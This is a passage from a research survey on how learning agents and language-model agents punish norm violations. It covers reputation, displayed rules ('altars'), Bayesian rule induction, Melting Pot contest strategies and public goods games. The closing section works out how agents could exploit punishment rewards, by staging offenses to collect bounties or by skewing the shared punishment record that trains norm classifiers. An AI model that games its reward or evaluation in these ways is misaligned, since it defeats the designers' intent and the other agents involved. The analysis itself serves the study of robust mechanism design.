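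They conclude that agents should punish others for what they have just done and not for their past. That is true almost by definition in this game, because the environment rewards punishing a player that defected in the latest round, whatever its history. Reputation therefore adds no information needed to decide whether to punish. An agent that punished a cooperator with a bad reputation would lose 10 points.

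Extra information can also make learning harder. Moves enter the network as 0 or 1, while reputations can grow into the thousands over 2,000 episodes. Unless the inputs are rescaled, the reputations may outweigh the moves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same reputations helped third-party populations when agents used them to decide whether to cooperate. Even then, third-party populations without reputations cooperated more until about episode 750.

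A reputation total also combines cooperation with punishment. An agent that defects and then correctly punishes its partner gains a net 1 point of reputation, the same as an agent that cooperates and punishes nobody. Two partners that defect and punish each other in every round would build excellent reputations while earning nothing (this report's calculation).

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested the two parts of reputation separately. Reputations based only on punishing produced the most cooperation in the first 500 episodes, but much less later. Reputations based only on cooperating and defecting did better in the long run, and the combination did best. Early in training, agents may learn more about each other from records of punishing because hardly any agents cooperate consistently yet.

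### When reputations are missing

Dasgupta and Musolesi assume that all agents receive complete and honest information about reputations through gossip. Other work suggests that cooperation can still occur when information is incomplete, depending on what is missing.

In Leung and colleagues' populations, agents that knew only how others had treated them reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 20% of games. The rate rose to over 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen one updated their partner preferences, and to over 90% when one randomly selected observer was added to each game. The agents could not punish each other, so the result shows that partner selection can work with limited information, but not whether judges could work with it too.

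Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, studied punishment in a mathematical model. A donor can give up *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*, and earns a good or bad reputation depending on what it does. If others observe only half of all actions, cooperation is just as stable as when they observe every action. Each action is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long.

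Cooperation is harder to maintain when a player's reputation is sometimes unknown. Under a cooperative norm, donors help unknown players as well as good ones, so a bad reputation matters only when somebody can identify it. If that happens with probability *q*, the most favorable norm without punishment requires

*qb* > *c*.

If donors instead punish players with bad reputations, at a cost of α to themselves and a loss of β to the target, the conditions become

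*q*(*b* + β) > *c* and *q*(*b* + β) > α.

This report derives both formulas from the model's payoffs, assuming that the recommended action always earns a good reputation and any other action earns a bad one. With *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, cooperation fails without punishment because 1.5 is less than 2. With β = 3, the stake rises to 3, and cooperation is stable as long as punishing costs less than 3.

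In this model, a good reputation makes up for the cost of punishing, which did not happen among learning agents with the payment of 7. The results are compatible because Kim and Murase ask whether a norm remains stable once everyone follows it, while Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents began with mostly random actions and had to discover the norm. Learning agents may never reach a norm that would be stable once they all followed it.

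### Larger groups

Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated the partner-selection experiments with groups of 5 to 30 agents. Groups of every size learned to cooperate at similar speeds. Larger groups cooperated slightly more under third-party punishment, but size made no clear difference under direct punishment.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether second-order free riding gets worse in larger groups. The simulation assigns each player one judge for each kind of punishment, whether the group has five members or thirty. If a judge doesn't punish, no other judge can do so in its place, unless both kinds of punishment are available. Letting every outsider see the game and decide whether to punish would be a harder test.

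### Who decides what deserves punishment

Agents learned to choose cooperative partners, to cooperate themselves and, in populations with direct punishment, to punish only defectors. The definition of an offense was built into the environment rather than learned: the environment checked the target's latest move and set the punisher's reward accordingly. Agents judging a target therefore faced only four possible inputs, each with a fixed correct answer. Dasgupta and Musolesi acknowledge this and suggest that future agents should develop their own norms.

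The environment also assigned reputations by the same standard. In practice, gossip can be incomplete or include false accusations, and agents may disagree about whether a punishment was correct. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) rely less on the environment in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents form reputations from local observations, without a predefined norm, and use them to reshape their own rewards. This increased cooperation in several spatial games, partly because agents with similar strategies formed clusters.

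An intermediate experiment would keep Dasgupta and Musolesi's game and rewards but make the environment classify moves unreliably. If it misclassified a fraction *e* of moves as their opposite, punishing an actual defector would earn an average of 2 − 12*e* points, which is a loss once *e* exceeds one sixth (calculated here). Agents that judged only by the moves they saw would then stop punishing, even though they could still identify every defector.

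## Giving agents a public source of the rule

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's game, agents learned which acts deserved punishment only by punishing and seeing what reward they got. An experimenter can instead post the rule where agents can read it but still leave the punishing to them. *Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a display called an altar. The idea is based on Hadfield and Weingast's account of public classifications.

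### An altar in the planting game

Trivedi and colleagues modified the *Melting Pot* planting game, which has sixteen agents and three colors of berry. In their version, a three-by-three patch in the center of the map, called the altar, shows red berries, the color that agents are supposed to plant. Each agent has a memory slot that is empty until the agent steps onto the altar. The slot then stores the altar's image, which the agent carries as an extra input. There is no penalty for visiting, but it takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

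Nobody tells the agents what the altar means. They have to discover that its color matches the payments for punishing. In *Altared Environments*, a zap always takes 10 points from the target, but the result for the agent that fires depends on the condition:

| Condition | Display | Firing at a red planter | Firing at anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | None | −10 | +10 |
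| Altar | Red berries | −10 | +10 |

The agents were ordinary independent learners. With free sanctioning, they never agreed on a color. In the other two conditions, more than 95% of the field was one color halfway through an episode, but several agents under the hidden rule were still free riding or planting other colors. The groups with an altar also earned the most throughout training. This comparison includes berries and the points agents lost when punished, but not the points they lost or gained by punishing others.

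Misdirected zaps became rarer in both conditions with a rule. Correct zaps kept increasing when there was an altar, whereas agents under the hidden rule almost entirely stopped punishing. Trivedi and colleagues consider the increase important because agents may stop planting once the field is red. But the increase also means agents were still breaking the rule. In the berry game, correct zaps eventually fell because there were fewer offenders.

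It's surprising that the altar helped, because it showed red in every episode and an agent could learn to zap anyone who wasn't red without ever looking at it. The display may have made this rule easier to learn, but the paper doesn't report how often agents visited the altar, so they may not have been consulting it. A useful control would be a patch that fills the memory slot with a meaningless image. If groups with that patch did just as well, the altar's content could not explain the gain.

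### A rule that keeps changing

A later experiment from the same project gave agents a reason to look at the altar. *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024) describes a commons game with seven agents and six apple patches, grouped into a red, a blue and a green zone. Agents may harvest in only one zone at a time. The environment picks the zone at random, favoring zones with more apples, and picks again when that zone runs low. If all three are depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire, which means nobody may harvest.

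A zap puts its target out of play for 25 steps. The agent that fires it loses 10 points, but gains 20 if the target was harvesting in the wrong zone. The control groups had the same changing rule and the same point gains and losses, but no display.

Agents learned to visit the altar consistently. Their groups had higher collective returns, depleted fewer apples, and made more correct zaps and fewer misdirected ones than the control groups.

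This reference calculated the value of a visit to the altar from the payments. If neighbors are spread evenly over the three zones, an agent that fires without checking the altar is right two times in three and gains an average of 3.3 points per shot. An agent that has checked can gain 10 points with every shot. Once more than half of the neighbors comply, firing without checking loses points on average, so the altar becomes more useful to punishers as compliance rises.

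However, the altar also shows agents where the food is, because the permitted zone usually has plenty of apples. An agent with no interest in punishing might visit the altar for that reason alone, and this could also reduce depletion. Keeping the altar but removing the rewards for punishing would separate this effect from the effect of punishment.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that an altar is authoritative only because all the agents know that the others will consult it before punishing. These experiments don't test that claim, because the punisher's incentive comes from the bounty, as in the berry game. A punisher receives the bounty for a zap that fits the altar's display whether or not any other agent has looked, so it has a reason to follow the altar even if nobody else does.

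### Several chieftains and one authority

A newcomer may also find several sources of rules and have to work out which one the group takes seriously. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) put an agent built on the language model GPT-4 into a simulated farming village with up to five crops. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which crop to harvest. The other villagers follow a script. Villagers punish verbally, by criticizing anyone who harvests the wrong crop.

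The newcomer's only instruction is to "be a good citizen". Its normative module, an added component for reasoning about rules, has it assess whether the community would criticize each action it is considering, and whether each chieftain would. The module then uses the weighted majority algorithm to give more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's.

As an invented example, suppose three chieftains call for apples, bananas and plums respectively, and the villagers follow the first. Each chieftain starts with a weight of 1, and the module halves that chieftain's weight after a wrong answer.

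| Action considered | Community's reaction | Apple chieftain | Banana chieftain | Plum chieftain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick bananas | Criticism | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pick apples | No criticism | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The plum chieftain keeps its full weight in the first round because it would also have objected to bananas. If one chieftain is always right, the algorithm's standard guarantee is that the agent makes at most three wrong predictions with three chieftains and 16 with a hundred (calculated here). The guarantee assumes the agent finds out how the community really reacts, but in this design a language model has to judge that from what it has seen.

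Sarkar and colleagues first tested a village where the villagers ignored the only chieftain, harvested another crop, and criticized anyone who obeyed the chieftain. With only one other villager, the newcomer often obeyed anyway, but with five it almost never did. An agent without the module kept obeying much of the time, despite the criticism.

The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The newcomer with the module harvested that chieftain's crop at least 90% of the time in every version. The agent without the module often failed to settle on that crop, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it. Sarkar and colleagues ran each version three times, and behavior settled within four to eight steps.

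The researchers describe these results as more stable cooperation and higher group welfare, but they measured only how often the newcomer picked the right crop. The agents' instructions described a group payoff for growing a single crop, but the game did not include one.

The newcomer could also have succeeded by copying its neighbors, because the chieftain they followed kept asking for apples. To test whether the newcomer had learned whom to follow, the experimenters could have that chieftain start asking for plums. A newcomer that recognized the chieftain's authority would switch at once, while one that copied its neighbors would wait to see what they did.

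They also did not measure whether the newcomer criticized the right villagers. In a sample dialogue, the newcomer complains that everyone is still rushing to harvest apples, although all four agents had harvested bananas in both previous rounds. The other villagers repeat the complaint almost word for word.

### Inferring the rule from behavior

An agent can also work out an explicit rule without any announcement. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), a learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules. These include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and obligations, such as cleaning the river when more than 30% of it is polluted. The learner initially gives each rule a probability of 5% and follows a rule once its probability reaches 95%.

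The experiments involve no punishment. The learner watches what other agents do and assumes that they all know the same rules and mostly follow them while pursuing their own rewards. After each action, it updates every candidate rule separately with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | action) = P(action | rule) P(rule) / [P(action | rule) P(rule) + P(action | no rule) (1 − P(rule))]

The learner calculates the probability of an action from its estimate of Q, the action's value to the agent that took it. The probability is proportional to exp(Q), so agents are more likely to take actions with higher values. Breaking a prohibition lowers Q by 1, which is also the reward for an apple.

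Suppose a neighbor can either take an apple from another agent's land or walk past it. Without a rule, taking it is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0. With a rule against it, the violation cost cancels the reward, so both are worth 0. (This example and the figures below are this reference's own, and they ignore movement costs and later rewards.)

| Neighbor's action | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule | Effect on the odds of the rule |
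|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the apple | 0.73 | 0.50 | Multiplied by 0.68 |
| Walks past | 0.27 | 0.50 | Multiplied by 1.86 |

If the neighbor walks past, the probability the learner assigns to the rule rises from 5% to about 9%. After the neighbor leaves ten apples alone in a row, it reaches 96% and the learner starts following the rule. A single theft then lowers it to 94.7%, just below the threshold, so the learner stops.

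Punishment could easily be added to this calculation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that punishment gives observers evidence that a rule exists as well as a motive to follow it. Suppose bystanders punish half of all thefts if there is a rule but only 5% if there isn't. Starting from 5%, seeing one punished theft would raise the probability of a rule to 26%, slightly more than seeing three apples left alone would. Seeing one unpunished theft would lower it to about 2%.

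In the main test, a learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, to which the learner assigned an average probability of only 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

The learner also adopted many rules that nobody followed. By the end, it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or about four real rules and nine false ones (this reference's estimate from the averages). For instance, it inferred a rule against moving when more than 55% of the river was polluted, because it never saw anyone do so. Agents kept cleaning the river, so it never became very dirty. The learner also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule because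 it updated each one separately.

False rules would matter more if the agents could punish, because a learner that enforced every rule it believed in would punish others for breaking nine rules that no other agent recognized. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) adapts the method to medical practice and adds an outside check on the rules, because agents might otherwise learn useless or irrational ones.

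Learners can also create rules together. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners in a world with no established rules and let them try out rules they were unsure of. The learners agreed on several, many of them useless. In about six of the 13 runs, they agreed not to move while facing east. In about eight, they agreed not to move when the river was very dirty, which would stop them from walking over to clean it. (The published table lists these frequencies as 0.46% and 0.61%, which must mean 46% and 61%.) The built-in penalty for breaking a rule probably helped sustain such rules, much as the pseudoreward helps a CNM group maintain a bad norm.

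### Published, inferred and classifier-learned rules

| | Altar | Chieftains and a normative module | Bayesian rule induction | CNM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Display | Announcements, checked against criticism | Other agents' behavior | Other agents' punishments |
| Time to learn it | One visit, for an agent trained to use the display | 4 to 8 steps | Up to 300 steps for most rules | 50 to 100 million steps before the freeze |
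| How to change it on purpose | Change the display and the payments | Have the chieftain announce a new crop | Get agents to behave differently | Get agents to punish differently before the freeze |
| Can people read it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a probability for each rule | Only by testing the classifier on images |

The learning times are not directly comparable. CNM agents start with random networks and have to learn to see, move and eat while they learn the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner starts with a list of possible rules, a working model of the world and a built-in preference for complying. GPT-4 can already interpret criticism of someone for harvesting the wrong crop.

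Even with that head start, learning a rule from behavior can be hard. In *NormGym*, language-model newcomers update a written guess at the hidden rule for 200 steps, then act on it in new episodes. The best model finished its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of those episodes.

A published rule is most useful when it has to change. If a disease stopped blue berries from ripening, agents with frozen CNM classifiers could not learn to enforce red instead, but somebody could change an altar's display from blue to red. This would help only if the agents had trained with changing displays, as in the commons experiment, because agents that had seen only one color would have had no reason to learn to respond to another.

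Agents would also need to go back to the altar. In the planting game, an agent's memory slot changes only when the agent steps on the altar, so agents that had not returned would keep punishing red planters while the others punished blue ones.

Bayesian learners could take longer to adjust because they assume the rule is fixed. In the apple example, a learner that had seen 100 apples left alone would need to see 148 thefts in a row before its confidence fell below 95% (calculated here). Giving less weight to old observations would help, but it would also make the learner quicker to forget rules it rarely sees anyone follow.

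In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, groups forgot their obligations even when newcomers replaced agents one at a time and agents lived for 600 steps. A rule against overharvesting survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps. Each role had only two agents, so a newcomer had just one other agent to learn its duties from. If the duties were posted, newcomers would not have to depend on seeing enough examples.

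When the rule is in words, people can see what an agent has got wrong. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, one of the newcomers that copied unenforced habits wrote down a rule that required three habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish", as well as the symbol that the group really required. A person reading it could spot and delete the extra requirements. With a CNM classifier, an experimenter would have to guess which images might reveal the same mistake.

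A group that can read the rule can still end up enforcing a bad one. If the altar showed blue and the environment rewarded agents accordingly, they would learn to punish anyone who planted red or green. Sarkar and colleagues' newcomer also looks only at which chieftain the villagers obey, not at whether the advice is good, so it can avoid a chieftain whom everyone ignores but would still follow one whose bad advice the whole village follows.

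Neither altar experiment tested what would happen if an altar's display stopped matching the payments. Agents that were still learning would probably come to ignore the display, since it would no longer help them earn the bounty, but agents that had finished learning would keep punishing according to it.

These displays and announcements are also unusually clear, because an agent can check a berry's color or a harvest zone directly. Hadfield argues that real rules are often ambiguous and incomplete, which is why a constitution needs courts to settle disputes about what it means. If an altar's rule were "don't take too many apples", two agents could consult it and still punish each other over how many is too many.

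## Whether learned punishment carries over to new partners and settings

Agents learn to punish in one group and one game, usually under one rule. Any of these can change after training, and the punisher may also meet a different kind of agent, such as a person or a language model. Researchers have mostly tested punishers with new partners.

### A new rule

In Köster and colleagues' berry game, practice in enforcing one taboo seemed to help agents enforce another, but both offenses produced the same mark. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) showed, with 314 people in Quebec, that people can apply what they learn about punishment to offenses that look nothing alike.

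Participants read about 17 breaches of everyday norms, such as swearing at a children's daycare. For each one, they chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them, or make a derogatory remark. They then saw how other people had reacted to 22 different breaches, 15 of which had drawn the same kind of punishment. Finally, they reacted to the first 17 again.

Among people who had mostly seen gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0%, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in the other two groups. Avoidance rose by 1.4 points among people who had mostly seen avoidance, and confrontation rose by 0.6 points among people who had mostly seen confrontation, but each increase was clearly larger than the change in only one of the other two groups. Participants' ratings of how inappropriate the breaches were did not change overall.

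People therefore learned a way of punishing from 22 examples and applied it to other breaches. But the effects were small, and participants only said what they would do. Every group watched people who punished a lot, so the study doesn't show whether watching tolerant people would make participants punish less.

A CNM classifier learns whom to punish but not how to punish them. Its output for a new kind of behavior may be arbitrary, as the yellow berry example suggested.

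### How *Melting Pot* scores agents among strangers

*Melting Pot* tests agents in scenarios, each of which combines a game with a background population of agents that the designers trained separately. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the game without limit, but they never meet the background agents before the test and can't learn during it.

Focal agents outnumber strangers in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode, where they have to fit in. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* adds a third test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. An agent that punishes but leaves all the cleaning to others would fail this test, because nobody would clean.

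The score is the average return of the *m* focal agents in the game:

score = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

The sum leaves out the background agents' returns, so a focal group that zaps every background agent and eats their berries can still score well. *Scalable Evaluation* suggests also measuring those returns, but only as a secondary measure.

Punishment is a good strategy in some scenarios but not in others. In one version of the planting game, two strangers join fourteen focal agents, and Agapiou and colleagues recommend sanctioning the strangers if they plant a different color from the residents. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four strangers that eat for 200 steps, clean for the next 200, and repeat. Agapiou and colleagues warn that some focal groups may concentrate on punishing these apparent free riders and earn little reward. In another scenario, the strangers do all the cleaning,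 and the focal agents do best by eating.

Success in training predicts these scores poorly. In a stag hunt, some agents trained to maximize the group's average reward did about as well in training as selfish agents, but among strangers they scored closer to agents acting at random. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, agents trained on the group's average reward were the only ones that did significantly better than random.

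### Punishing strangers who don't respond

The economists' token game shows how a good punisher can fail among strangers. Suppose an agent always contributes its 20 tokens and spends five tokens to take 15 from each free rider. It trained with agents that learned to contribute because of this. The strangers in the test always free ride, whatever happens to them. The table compares this punisher with an agent that never contributes or punishes. (All the figures are this reference's own, and they allow a player's total to fall below zero.)

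| Group | Each punisher's tokens per round | Each non-punisher's tokens per round |
|---|---|---|
| Four focal agents, as in training | 32 | 20 |
| Three focal agents and one stranger | 19 | 20 |
| One focal agent and three strangers | −7 | 20 |

The punishers do much better in training but worse in both tests. If the single stranger in the second row started contributing after its first punishment, the punishers would average 30.7 tokens over ten rounds. The punishers' score therefore depends mainly on what the stranger learned before meeting them.

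Zaps normally deter an agent because it learns from being hit. *Melting Pot* turns off learning during the test, so a zap can change an unfamiliar agent's behavior only if that agent has already learned to act differently after being hit.

A zap still has its physical effect on any agent. A hit in Clean Up puts a free rider out of play for 50 steps, and a frozen agent in the planting game can't plant the wrong color. But this takes constant zapping. To keep three free riders out of the orchard, four residents would together need to land a hit about every 17 steps (calculated here) while also cleaning the river.

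### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition that used this protocol. The competition had four games: Clean Up, the planting game, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which nine agents claim territory by coloring walls. It did not include Commons Harvest, so it provides no evidence about punishment in the apple commons.

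Teams could practice on 22 public scenarios. The organizers then tested 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios and averaged each team's scores across games. They scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best standard learning method that Agapiou and colleagues had tested. Eight teams scored above 1.

The winning team did not train its agents but wrote separate rules for each game and improved them by watching the agents play. Other leading teams used reinforcement learning or mixed it with hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, and that strangers often earned little when playing with high-scoring teams, especially those with hand-written rules. In the territory game, for instance, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then shared the land.

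The contest organizers fitted a statistical model to eight entries to estimate their abilities. The estimates for Clean Up in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* varied widely, from 1.28 to 2.22 on the model's own scale. All eight entries had low estimates for the planting game, and the best of them at planting was weak at nearly everything else.

There is no mention of punishment in the published Clean Up strategies. The winning team's agents use a prearranged signal to divide the work. They line up along a wall at the start, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners. A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it has seen no pollution for 20 steps, or if it sees two or three other agents already in the water, which lets helpful strangers take over the cleaning.

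### How the entrants punished in the planting game

Punishment had a larger role in the planting game, where four of the leading teams described how their agents decided whom to zap:

| Team | Source of the behavior | Rule or reward for zapping |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows, the winner | Hand-written | Zap a green agent if one comes within range |
| monkey_king | Hand-written | Zap a green or blue agent unless a red or grey one is in the beam's range |
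| Tess-v1 | Learned | Reward of 1, later 0.5, for removing an agent that plants a color other than red; penalty of 0.1 for removing a red planter |
| MeltingTeam | Learned | No reward for zapping; penalty of 2 for being zapped |

The team monkey_king effectively wrote a norm into its agents. The agents punish others for planting the wrong color but don't punish grey agents, so the rule enforces the group's choice of color but doesn't discourage free riding.

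Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for punishing, similar to the bounty in the berry game. The penalty for a mistake was so small that an agent that removed others regardless of color would still gain reward on average if more than 9% of them planted the wrong color, or 17% after the team cut the reward (calculated here). The equivalent threshold in CNM is two thirds.

Tess-v1 also had a problem similar to one that Vinitsky and colleagues suspected in CNM. When the agents trained only with each other, they all eventually planted red, and with nobody left to punish, they unlearned the value of zapping. The team first trained eight of its agents alongside eight that acted at random, then four alongside twelve, so that there were always offenders to punish. The trained agents kept practicing punishment, but random agents don't stop offending when punished, so the punishers got no practice in deterring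 anyone.

MeltingTeam came closest to testing whether a motive to punish helps. It tried various rewards for zapping and for being zapped, and got its best results when it gave no reward for zapping. But it didn't publish the scores for each setting, and its agents could still learn to zap for other reasons.

No team reported a comparison with the beam disabled, so the contest doesn't show how much punishment contributed to any score. It is also unclear why agents zap green strangers, since doing so may defend the group's color but also removes a competitor whose losses don't count in the score.

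### Norm classifiers among new partners

None of the sources used for this reference reports a score for CNM, or for any other reinforcement learning agent with a norm classifier, with held-out partners. This is surprising, because five of CNM's six designers also worked on *Melting Pot*. Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents with the same partners the agents had trained with. In the closest available test, Sarkar and colleagues placed a language-model newcomer in an unfamiliar village, but they scored only its choice of crop.

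A CNM agent would probably do badly in a group with a different norm. Suppose four agents from a red-planting group join twelve that plant green. The visitors' frozen classifiers still label zapping green planters as appropriate, so the visitors would punish the residents for following the local norm. If the residents also punish planting red, they could zap the visitors for that as well as when competing with them for berries.

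The standard protocol might be unfair to CNM, however, because it gives the visitors' classifiers no chance to learn the new group's norm. A better test would score the visitors on arrival and again after their classifiers had trained on the residents' record of zaps. The visitors' policies could stay frozen throughout. Retraining the classifier might change whom an agent punishes without further policy training, because the classifier's output feeds into the policy. It would be less likely to make the agent plant green, since the classifier evaluates only neighbors.

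### A new game

*Scalable Evaluation* defines an agent's policy for one game only, because what an agent can see and do may differ from game to game. Contest teams therefore submitted separate agents for each game. MeltingTeam used much the same learning method throughout, but it designed new rewards and trained new agents for each game. This shows that a learning method can carry over to new games, but it doesn't show that a trained punisher can.

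Many *Melting Pot* games share the same movements, field of view and some kind of beam. An experimenter could therefore train agents to punish in the planting game, move them to Clean Up, and test whether they learn to punish there faster than untrained agents. They should if chasing and aiming are general skills, but they might also bring bad habits, such as zapping anyone who is green. None of the studies cited here ran this experiment.

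Language models can play a new game without training on it because they can read its rules, but small changes in presentation can alter their behavior. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reversed the order of the two actions listed in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, although the payoffs and wording were the same.

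### Language models in games designed for people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human punishment, so experiments can test whether they use it as people do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions and chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group had its own pot, which otherwise worked as in the economists' token game. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment again took three from the target, while each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one.

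If nobody punished, an agent earned 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
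| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others, though not all of them were free riders. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, but o3-mini at medium reasoning never did and usually gave about half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each.

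GPT-4o earned the most and did not punish at all. Llama contributed five more tokens per round than GPT-4o but earned less. A contributed token adds 0.6 to the players' combined earnings and a token spent on punishment removes 4, so one token of punishment cancels the gain from almost seven contributed tokens. Llama's earnings imply that each agent spent about one token per round on punishment, even though Llama strongly preferred rewards (these figures are calculated here). o3-mini at high reasoning earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

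Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose whether to face sanctions, so their results don't show whether punishment raised contributions. Two studies from 2026 ran a similar game with and without punishment, using groups of four. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas among people it raises them by roughly 12 tokens out of 20.

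Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest tended to punish low contributors. The misdirected punishment wasn't retaliation, since in two of those three sizes it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo considers the pattern unstable because it also changed with the word used for punishment in the instructions.

In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of what agents had to give. Models that spent more on punishment had larger drops, but this correlation can't show whether punishing discouraged contributions or low contributions provoked punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions stayed the same.

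Punishment also had less room to raise contributions than it does among people, whose contributions usually decline over a game without punishment. Only one of the eleven models in the study showed that decline, and four were contributing at least 97% of their tokens by the end.

Punishment sometimes works among language models. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a public goods game in which agents punished early and the group then kept contributing more without further punishment. Most of the failures involve small models or models released before 2026, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

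Guzman Piedrahita, Teo and Bin Tareaf each tested groups made up of a single model, so every punisher had the same training as its targets. A mixed group would be a harder test, because a model that uses fines to change behavior could meet agents that ignore them or people who retaliate.

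## How learned punishment can be exploited

Punishers may also meet partners that try to profit from punishment. Few experiments test this with agents that learned to punish from reward, so the weaknesses described first, and their figures, are this reference's own deductions from the published designs. Researchers have tested these weaknesses only in part, if at all. The direct evidence of deliberate abuse comes from language-model agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, July 2026).

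### Staging offenses for a bounty

If agents earn a bounty for punishing offenders, two of them could try to collect it repeatedly by taking turns breaking the rule on purpose and punishing each other for it. This fails in the berry game of Köster and colleagues, where the pair would lose a total of 20 points each time, or 16 counting the 4 points from the taboo berry.

More generally, suppose that punishing costs *c*, the bounty is *b*, and the target loses *L*. Punishing is worthwhile if *b* is more than *c*. Staging an offense fails if the punisher's net gain is smaller than the target's loss:

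*b* − *c* < *L*

The bounty therefore has to be between *c* and *c* + *L*. In the berry game this range is 20 to 55 points, and the bounty of 35 is well inside it. Other designs leave less room:

| Game | Punisher's net gain | Target's loss | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry game | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a payment of 12 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Planting game with an altar | 10 | 10 | 0 |
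| Commons game with an altar | 10 | 25 steps of harvesting | Positive if the target would have collected less than 10 points |

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's prisoner's dilemma, a payment above 13 would make the punishment profitable for the pair. Defecting also reduces the pair's combined score in the game by 2 points, so staging an offense would be profitable only if the payment were above 15.

The commons game with an altar looks the most vulnerable. If an apple is worth 1 point, as in the standard game, an agent will rarely miss ten apples in 25 steps, so two agents could profit by taking turns to harvest in the wrong zone. Independent learners might never discover this, because the offender loses each time and gains only when its partner offends in turn. Two agents with the same owner, trained on their combined reward, would discover it more easily.

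An agent can exploit a pseudoreward more easily because it doesn't need another agent's help. The closest thing to a test is the Coin Game experiment by Tang and colleagues, where agents with an unspecified version of CNM came to punish every action. If each punishment took 1.1 reward from both the punisher and the punished agent, an agent would gain by punishing whenever the pseudoreward was above 1.1, but two agents punishing each other would both gain only if it was above 2.2. Between those values, each agent would keep punishing although both would be better off if they stopped.

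### Distorting the public record

CNM classifiers learn from a record of everyone's punishments, so an agent can influence the norm by choosing whom to zap. In the earlier example of 1,000 opportunities, agents zapped grey free riders 8% of the time and red planters 4% of the time, and the classifiers classified only the grey free riders as punishable. If agents had zapped red planters in 30 more of those opportunities, the rate for red would also have been 8%, and the classifiers would have output 0.5 for both groups and no longer distinguished them. With one more zap on a red planter, they would have classified red planters as punishable and grey free riders as not.

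If sixteen agents share the opportunities equally, each has about 47 chances to zap a red planter and normally takes two of them. A single agent could erase the distinction by taking 32, if we ignore the time its beam needs to recharge.

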